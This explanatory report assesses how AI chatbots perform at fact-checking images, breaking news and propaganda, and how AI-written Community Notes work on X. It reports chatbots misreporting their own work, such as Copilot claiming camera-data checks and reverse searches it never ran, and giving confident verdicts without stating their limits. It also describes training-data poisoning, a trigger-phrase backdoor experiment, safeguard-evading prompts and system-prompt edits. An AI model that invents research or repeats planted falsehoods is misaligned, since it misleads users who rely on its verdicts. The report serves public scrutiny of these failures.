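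Some answers also described research that the chatbots had not done. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have read a photograph's camera data, run reverse image searches on three sites and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture in Moscow. The photograph showed an earthquake in Myanmar, and the file Copilot received contained no camera data.

Models are more useful for suggesting a location that a person can then check. Bellingcat, a group that specialises in verifying images, tested 24 models on its own holiday photographs from every continent. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Google's AI Mode was the best at identifying the location. In an earlier Bellingcat test, several OpenAI models did better than Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. Models could therefore help with a photograph that nobody has posted before, since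 a reverse image search would have no copy to find. *M4FC* found that many models could recognise a location but had trouble matching the picture to a satellite view of it, which is how fact-checkers often confirm where someone filmed a video.

### Recognising generated pictures

All ten photographs in the Tow Center's test were real, but every model labeled at least one of them AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mislabeled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, citing a "thorough reverse search" that had found no copy in reputable news outlets. It treated a failed search as evidence that the photograph was fake.

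NewsGuard tested for the opposite error, mistaking AI-generated videos for real ones. Its analysts made 20 videos of false news events with Sora, OpenAI's video generator (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Sora adds a moving logo to its videos, so the analysts used a free online tool to make a second version of each video without the logo. They showed both versions to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version.

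| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The failures include answers in which the chatbot declined to judge. Counting these as failures is harsh, since a chatbot that can't detect generated video should disclose that, but the chatbots rarely did. ChatGPT disclosed this limitation in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated.

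The chatbots relied heavily on the logo. When it was present, they often also cited distortions and unnatural lighting, though the copies without the logo presumably had the same flaws. Such details may lead users to think the model examined the video when it mostly relied on the logo. Grok also sometimes misinterpreted the logo, and attributed one video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

The Tow Center tested chatbots only on real pictures and NewsGuard only on fakes, so neither test shows how well a chatbot tells the two apart. People aren't good at this either. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that Americans recognised 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-generated, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, which is close to guessing.

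Specialised detectors also struggle to keep up with new image generators. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on 12,095 text-heavy images, some real and some made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best method overall, which looks at how neighbouring pixels relate, was still vulnerable to structured layouts and to ordinary processing after an image was made. Models that read both images and text struggled with highly organised text. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) presents a detector that beat earlier ones on 24 test sets but did worse on images from the latest generators than on the standard tests.

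A more dependable approach is for the company whose tool makes a picture to mark it invisibly, as Google does with its SynthID watermark. In five tests, Gemini recognised every image from Google's Nano Banana Pro after NewsGuard had removed the visible mark. Chatbots had done worse with their own companies' images in 2025, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. One picture in that report, which a web developer in the Philippines had made with an earlier Google tool, had over a million views.

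OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark for its images in May 2026 and opened a public page for checking them. According to OpenAI, its images also carry a record of their origin in the file's metadata, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. In July, OpenAI extended the watermark and the check to some audio. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that these measures cover only OpenAI's products. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a picture is real, though a positive one is good evidence that it was generated.

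### News that is still changing

In the first hours after an event, a model may find almost no reliable sources. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims from June 2025. They debunked the claims 60% of the time and otherwise repeated them or gave no useful answer. NewsGuard blamed the failures partly on the delay before accurate reporting appeared, by which time the false claims had already spread widely. One rumour that month was that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that Grok and Perplexity both told users on X that it was true.

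Even after reliable pages appear, models may rely on the wrong ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 49% from memory and 70% with web search. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49%. These scores are lower than they would be on ordinary questions, because many of the questions came from a set whose creators kept revising each one until leading models failed.

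When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered incorrectly, it was mainly because conflicting pages had misled them, even though they had also found the information they needed. To study this, the researchers gave models fixed sets of documents. For a question about the record number of Album of the Year awards, one page was out of date and gave a tie at four wins. Another named Taylor Swift, who holds the record among artists, but the question did not ask about that record. A third was fabricated and credited someone else with six wins. The table shows how GPT-5.4 mini performed as the researchers made the documents more misleading.

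| Documents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only pages that support the right answer | 71% |
| With outdated pages added | 65% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a different question | 56% |
| With fabricated pages and old pages under new dates as well | 43% |
| The same mixture, with web addresses hidden | 34% |

Outdated pages alone did little damage, because the model could usually trust the newest page. It had more trouble when the newest page was irrelevant or false. Web addresses helped because the researchers had put the false pages on absurd sites such as "totally-real-news.info", but a real hoax may have a much more ordinary address. Accuracy on the mixture with addresses rose from 43% to 58% when a model first judged each document's relevance and reliability, but the same step made GLM-4.7-Flash, a weaker model, considerably less accurate.

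All these questions had an answer somewhere on the web, but a model checking a video from this morning may have to judge conflicting pages that are all wrong.

### Grok in the first days of the Israel-Iran war

The largest study of a chatbot in such conditions is *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. Using GPT-4.1, it identified nearly 130,000 as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verification.

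DFRLab didn't grade all those posts, so the study gives no overall error rate. Its evidence on accuracy comes from a few viral examples. The best documented is an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. When he asked Grok himself, its answer contradicted him. Other users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times.

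Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited the text "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

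The note clearly changed Grok's replies. It was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still called the footage real. Those 67 replies came after the note, so at most 245 came before it, and the 31% represents at most about 76 wrong confirmations.

Accurate news sometimes made Grok's answers worse. It cited reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN as evidence that a second AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was real. The reports covered real strikes but had nothing to do with the video. A model that checks a video by looking for evidence of the event it shows will tend to accept fakes that resemble real events.

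Grok did better on a claim that no search could have settled. A post alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently answered that it couldn't verify this.

### An altered photograph of a real dinner

The same confusion between an event and a picture of it arose 15 months later, after President Trump hosted a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026. By the next morning, people on X were sharing a photograph in which Elon Musk appeared to balance cutlery on his finger at the table. The photograph was believable partly because a genuine video from March 2025 shows him doing much the same at another dinner.

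In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) describes asking Grok whether a picture of Musk at a dinner was real. Grok replied that it was and correctly named the dinner, the date and the hosts. When Novak asked about the way Musk was holding his cutlery, Grok called it a casual gesture. Novak then asked again whether the picture was real. Grok replied confidently that it was, because the people, clothing and room all matched the documented event.

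The picture was an altered version of a real photograph of the dinner, which Kevin Dietsch had taken for Getty Images. Confirming the guests and the room couldn't reveal the change because both matched the real event. Comparing the picture with Dietsch's original, which was easy to find online, would have revealed it.

The other chatbots did better. ChatGPT identified the picture as altered. Gemini also rejected it because Musk's fork and spoon seemed to fuse together, a detail users can check for themselves. Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence to decide. One picture is weak evidence that ChatGPT and Gemini are generally good at spotting fakes, especially given their results on the Sora videos.

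People made similar mistakes about the dinner. Another fabricated picture showed Trump, Xi, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman posing together. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, called it "Photo of the year" and later deleted his post. Neither fake had a Community Note when Novak wrote about them.

### Real footage that Grok dated to 2017

A chatbot can do at least as much harm by rejecting genuine footage as by accepting fake footage. On 18 October 2025, the American news channel MSNBC showed aerial video from Boston Common of a "No Kings" protest against Trump. Grok repeatedly told users that the footage was from 2017.

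Grok had apparently taken the date from a Community Note that X had not approved. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, of the fact-checking team BBC Verify, found that an experimental AI contributor had proposed the note. None of its three links supported the claim that the footage was old. A screenshot published by Lead Stories shows the proposal with the warning "Not shown on X. Needs ratings", so ordinary readers didn't see it under the post.

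Screenshots of the note and of Grok's answers then spread as evidence against the protesters. One account called the broadcast "the biggest FRAUD in American history". Senator Ted Cruz shared the footage and asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". His post later disappeared from his account.

Fact-checkers dated the footage in several independent ways. BBC Verify ran reverse image searches on multiple frames and found no copies from before the protest. PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had shown the video at about 11:35 that morning, and found similar views from four Boston stations and one in New Hampshire. Lead Stories compared landmarks in the video with those in real footage from August 2017, when a crowd had gathered in a different part of the park. MSNBC also confirmed the date.

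Footage may still be old even if a search finds no earlier copies. Copeland explains that a search engine can miss old copies, and some old footage has never been online before. That is why the broadcasts and landmarks mattered here. A chatbot could in principle have made the same comparisons, but only by looking at the other broadcasts instead of reading what people wrote about this one.

Grok had made almost the same mistake a month earlier. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* (2025) reports that Grok said genuine police footage of a London crowd was from a 2020 protest in Trafalgar Square. Landmarks in the footage show that the police filmed it on Whitehall.

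### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began testing routinely for such errors in February 2026. Just before publishing an article, its reporters asked ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asked it again after the article appeared. In August 2026 Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

The 39 entries can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked. Several entries also cover more than one model. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 from ChatGPT and 7 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If every model answered the same questions, Grok clearly did worst.

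Pictures and video account for 27 of those 33 entries. About half involve fabricated or edited material that a model accepted as real, such as an AI-generated image of the cabin window that a Ryanair passenger was nearly sucked through. Most of the rest involve genuine footage that a model attributed to the wrong event. Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a gas explosion in Russia for a fire in Belfast, and ChatGPT took a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. Gemini 3.1 Pro also called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.

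OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used its API, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The objection about links is serious because a model that can't open a link has to produce an answer without the picture. This might explain why ChatGPT described an AI-generated image of a political rally as "the East Lancs car boot sale". Even so, an answer produced without access to the picture should include a warning to the user.

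Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that most people don't use Gemini through the API. Two of the three models were from an older generation, but the third, 3.1 Pro, belongs to the Gemini 3 family, which Full Fact describes as Google's most recent. It is also unclear whether using the API made the results worse, because Renault and colleagues found that Grok's answers were closer to the fact-checkers' through the API than on X. X did not respond to Full Fact.

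### After a fact-check appears

Full Fact's second round of questions shows how much chatbots depend on someone else having already checked a claim. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window corrected itself once the article was online, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election celebration. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they corrected their answers about an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok also corrected its error about the Boston protest, and began citing BBC Verify after a member of the BBC Verify team posted on X.

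Some models still gave wrong answers after Full Fact published its articles. Two other Gemini models still called the Artemis picture real, and Grok continued to accept a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok had also falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had accused the UK of losing its "moral compass". After Full Fact's article, it dropped that claim but wrongly denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

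Only six of the 39 entries are from after publication, and the other 33 are from before. If Full Fact repeated all its questions, that is a large improvement, though it would not have helped a user who asked on the first day. The improvement would also weaken part of Google's defence. Google reported that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims on retesting, but it retested them after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when many of the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find.

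## Planted falsehoods, missing sources and owners' instructions

A model can read its sources correctly and still give a wrong verdict if the sources are wrong. The June 2025 rumour about Chinese military planes in Iran relied on a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that seemed to show a cargo plane over the country. According to *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au both ran the story. NewsGuard gives News.com.au 100 out of 100 for reliability, so a chatbot that ignored every poorly rated site would still have found the story. Six of 11 chatbots told NewsGuard that it was true. NewsGuard's analysts disproved it by looking up the flight numbers and writing to Flightradar24.

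False stories can reach a model through a search or during training. The company that runs the model can also tell it which sources to trust or ignore.

### False stories spread by governments

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard gave NPR, the American public radio network, 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had circulated since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?" In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web.

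NPR then judged each of the 180 answers on three criteria: whether it opened with a correct yes or no or challenged the false premise at once, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as failures, and the rest as muddled.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Meta AI did less well on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it (a fake video had used the magazine's name). It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could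 find no official confirmation.

NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This test was lenient, since one sound link was enough to pass and a user might click on a different one. Even so, the chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than the search pages did. Yandex may account for part of the gap, since it would probably do badly on Russian propaganda.

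The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Overall, they debunked the stories more often than not, but they left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the story.

Google objected to the method, telling NPR that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. The first objection has some force against the debunking rate, where NPR counted muddled answers as failures, but less against the comparison with search, where it counted only answers that didn't challenge the story at all. The second is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often ordinary users are misled, but the test was about what happens when a person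 does ask such a question. The failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary, though similar ones may still fail.

State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sources may have caused the failures, or some stories may have been so obscure that Claude had little else to cite and would have done poorly anyway.

### Why reported failure rates vary

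NewsGuard's own regular tests usually sound more alarming. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. They could still have debunked up to 72%, close to the three-quarters in NPR's test.

The results also vary a lot between rounds, as NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) show.

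| Month | Repeated a false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers from the chatbots nearly doubled in the year to August 2025. The share of debunks also rose, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard links this to their gaining web search, which gave them information to answer with. Whether they got worse overall depends on how much more harmful a false answer is than no answer.

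The rate of false answers in NewsGuard's tests rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025. Some chatbots may have changed in that month, but the claims used to test them also changed. NewsGuard used ten claims in August, so each accounted for a tenth of the answers. Replacing a claim that no chatbot gets wrong with one that they all get wrong would raise the rate by ten points.

The prompts matter just as much. Euronews (2025) explains that NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a malicious prompt meant to get around the model's safeguards. Critics say the last two provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that some real users have agendas and that propagandists do use chatbots to produce material. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but an ordinary user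 can learn little from the combined figure. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malicious ones. Its combined rate is 33%, although someone who asks neutrally gets a bad answer only 10% of the time. A NewsGuard test of Mistral's Le Chat, described in Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*, found an error rate of about 10% on neutral prompts and worse results on the others.

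NPR's test should have been easier than NewsGuard's. It used no malicious prompts, and some of its stories were seven months old, which gave reporters time to debunk them. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading.

Averages also hide large differences between chatbots. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time, Gemini 17% and Perplexity almost half the time, according to The Decoder. Each chatbot was tested on ten claims with three prompts per claim, so Claude's 10% is three answers out of 30 and Gemini's 17% is five. A gap of two answers could easily reverse the next month.

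### Flooding the web

The best-known suspected attempt to plant falsehoods in chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in bulk. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. NewsGuard concluded that the network was aiming at chatbots rather than readers, a tactic the American Sunlight Project calls "LLM grooming".

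In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false stories in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) put the failure rate on the network's claims at 24%, even with non-responses included.

If planted pages influence a chatbot through its web searches, the company can block the sites. Their influence is harder to remove from a model that has already trained on them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for such pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still only one in every 50,000 pages of a single monthly crawl.

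A model doesn't necessarily absorb every text in the archive. DFRLab gave a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. But it couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian operation, even though the archive contained nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. DFRLab couldn't run the test on Pravda because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. A model that can recite an article from its first line also won't necessarily repeat the article's claim when a user asks whether it is true.

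DFRLab also cites an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised large models. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing their answers about Ukraine.

### Data voids

The other explanation is that chatbots cite propaganda when they find nothing better. This lack of good sources, called a data void, also led Google to recommend eating rocks. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the two explanations in April 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, and read all 416 answers.

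Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 warned readers about the claim in some way, and four used the site to support it. All the citations came in response to narrow questions that matched particular Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories in Armenia, and none in response to broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The researchers conclude that missing coverage explains the citations better than grooming does.

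The researchers also criticise NewsGuard's 33% figure. NewsGuard hadn't published all its prompts, some of them were obscure and designed to evade safeguards, and the researchers say the count mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own questions were all neutral, which would lower the rate they found. They also asked about NewsGuard's stories a month after its report had drawn attention to them, so the companies had had time to react.

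The evidence against flooding is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers expected a successful flood to produce Pravda citations on all kinds of questions, but a flood should have most effect on questions where there is little else to find. They reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it doesn't seem to be targeting gaps in coverage. But a network that publishes millions of articles can fill those gaps without targeting them.

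By their count, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Most of the errors therefore had no visible link to the Pravda network. Gemini may have made things up, or absorbed the claims in training from Pravda or from sites that copied it.

Other work supports the importance of missing sources without ruling out planting. NPR describes a working paper by Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Riddle Russia summarises a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), in which chatbots linked to pro-Kremlin sources far more often when asked about NATO or peace talks than when asked about Ukrainian refugees. Lawfare argues that both mechanisms are at work, which seems most likely. Blocking known propaganda sites would help when they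 publish large numbers of false stories, but a chatbot would still have no sources on the laboratories in Armenia until someone published a reliable account.

### State media and the language of the question

State media can influence a model even if nobody intends it to. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*), Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first compared a public collection of Chinese-language training text with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites from the training text would leave most of the copies.

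The researchers then gave a small model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it answered that China is a democracy. Training on other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but by less.

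The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in two languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about as often as chance would predict. The team then studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers to questions in its language favoured its government. These models are old, but *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority by the same researchers, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

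The study measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate, so it doesn't show how often a fact-check would be wrong. The comparison between countries is only a correlation. The researchers accept that the results of each of their six studies could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. They have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence LLMs.

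Searching in the local language can have a similar effect. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that 16.7% of AI systems' citations went to state-controlled outlets when the question was in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% when it was in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. ISD found that language made little difference, but it tested only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, not Russian.

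NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. In NPR's English-language test, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. The developer's country may matter too. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time in another NewsGuard audit.

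Independent publishers are making the imbalance worse by blocking the software that collects web pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state-funded and public media in English-language web archives. Outlets under government control supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last jump, from about 60% to 93%, happened mainly because independent broadcasters' pages disappeared. State-funded and public media together make up only about 0.2% of the English archive, but their share is much larger in some languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

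Li and colleagues also had four older models answer questions about disputed territories after reading state media. Accuracy fell in 8 of 16 comparisons and rose in 2. Reading Wikipedia instead improved accuracy in 7 of 8 comparisons, but the researchers had taken the correct answers from Wikipedia, so the contrast with state media isn't fair.

### Claims missing from the cited pages

An AI summary can be inaccurate even when its sources are good. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 of Google's AI summaries. An LLM split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages its summary cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

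| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

One summary stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

An unsupported claim can still be true. The software didn't read social media posts or videos, which many of the summaries cited. If every doubtful claim that those posts and videos might support were counted as supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather figures had often changed by the time the software fetched the page. The LLM's judgements seem sound, since they matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 cases.

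Summaries about politics did better than average, with 6% of claims unsupported. Xu and colleagues found little connection between how credible the cited sites were and how faithfully the summaries reported them, so citing better sites wouldn't remove these errors. The software compared each claim with all the cited pages it could read, so Google's statement to NPR that a summary sometimes draws on several pages explains little here.

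### Grok's instructions in 2025

A company can also change a chatbot's verdicts through the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see. In February 2025 users got Grok to display its prompt, which included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this on X. He blamed an employee who had added the line without approval, and xAI removed it.

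The instruction is well documented, but the explanation for it comes only from the company. The episode also doesn't show how many answers changed. The danger for fact-checking is that a user who asked about one of Musk's posts could have received a verdict that left out his critics, with no sign that anything was missing.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. Waight and colleagues cite this acknowledgement as an example of direct control over a model. Musk had often posted about attacks on white South Africans, and many people inferred that he was responsible, but xAI didn't say who had made the change. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts.

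A month later, a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier. Musk called this a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. When Grok cited the media watchdog Media Matters and *Rolling Stone* magazine that month, he told it, "Your sourcing is terrible." In early July the published prompt gained an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

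Musk's complaints and the new instruction are both on record. The claim that the complaints led to the instruction is an inference, but a reasonable one, because Musk controls the company and had promised a change.

The instruction's effect on Grok's fact-checks is harder to determine. Mantzarlis still found Grok relying on mainstream sources in 2026, so the instruction didn't cut it off from them, but it could have changed some verdicts. To find out, researchers would need to compare Grok's answers to the same questions from just before and just after the change. Even that comparison would miss anything xAI altered in training, which doesn't appear in the published prompts.

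## AI-written Community Notes in live use

xAI can change Grok's answers by editing its instructions, but an AI-written Community Note reaches ordinary readers only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Their ratings are public, so researchers can compare how people judge AI and human fact-checks.

### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's software tries to explain every rating with one formula, set out by Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*:

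r = μ + α + β + γδ + ε

Here r is the rating and μ is the overall average. α is the rater's general tendency to like notes, and β is the note's helpfulness, which X uses to decide whether to show it. γ is the rater's viewpoint and δ is the note's, so their product raises the predicted rating when the two match and lowers it when they are opposed. ε is the remaining error.

The software looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without using any information about people's politics. People who tend to like the same notes therefore end up with similar viewpoint values. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice these values closely follow the left-right divide.

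X's guide to the algorithm has long listed β = 0.40 as the usual threshold for showing a note. Suppose the average rating is 0.3, nobody is unusually lenient, and 100 people rate two notes on the Harwick flood post. Eighty support the council (viewpoint +1) and 20 oppose it (−1). One note calls the post a smear, and the other explains that the missing money had paid for a finished barrier.

| | "Smear" note | "Barrier" note |
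|---|---|---|
| Council supporters who rate it helpful | 100% | 80% |
| Council opponents who rate it helpful | 0% | 80% |
| All raters who rate it helpful | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (δ) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness (β) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown | No | Yes |

A simple vote would treat the notes alike, but the formula predicts that someone midway between the two camps would give the "smear" note 0.5, only 0.2 above the average, and the "barrier" note 0.8.

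The example leaves out a correction for small numbers of ratings. To estimate β, the software subtracts the other terms from each rating, adds up the remainders and divides by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant were 5, the "barrier" note would score 0.33 after ten ratings and 0.44 after 40, so it would need more than ten ratings to pass. X applies other checks too. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, describes a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even if most are positive.

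### How AI writers join and how much they write

To enter X's programme, a developer registers an account and has the AI write trial notes. According to Miller and colleagues, the AI's 50 most recent notes must pass three tests. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the claim without giving an opinion. None of the tests checks whether the notes are correct. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 later submitted notes to raters.

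X then sets each writer's daily limit by its success rate, which is the number of notes raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by the total. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

The Tow Center identified eight AI accounts in the programme's first two months, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). R Street found 24 active accounts by March 2026. Two months later, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors were writing half of the notes readers saw.

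| Period | AI accounts counted | Their share of visible notes |
|---|---|---|
| September to early November 2025 | Eight | 5% to 10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's own writer only | 52% |

X's own writer, the Community Writer, dominates the programme. It uses the same public interface as outside developers and drafts notes with two versions of Grok. In June 2026 its largest feed contained 682,889 posts. A model picked out about 117,000 that seemed likely to earn a note, and Grok drafted notes for 76,787 of them. After several filters, the writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and raters approved notes on 946.

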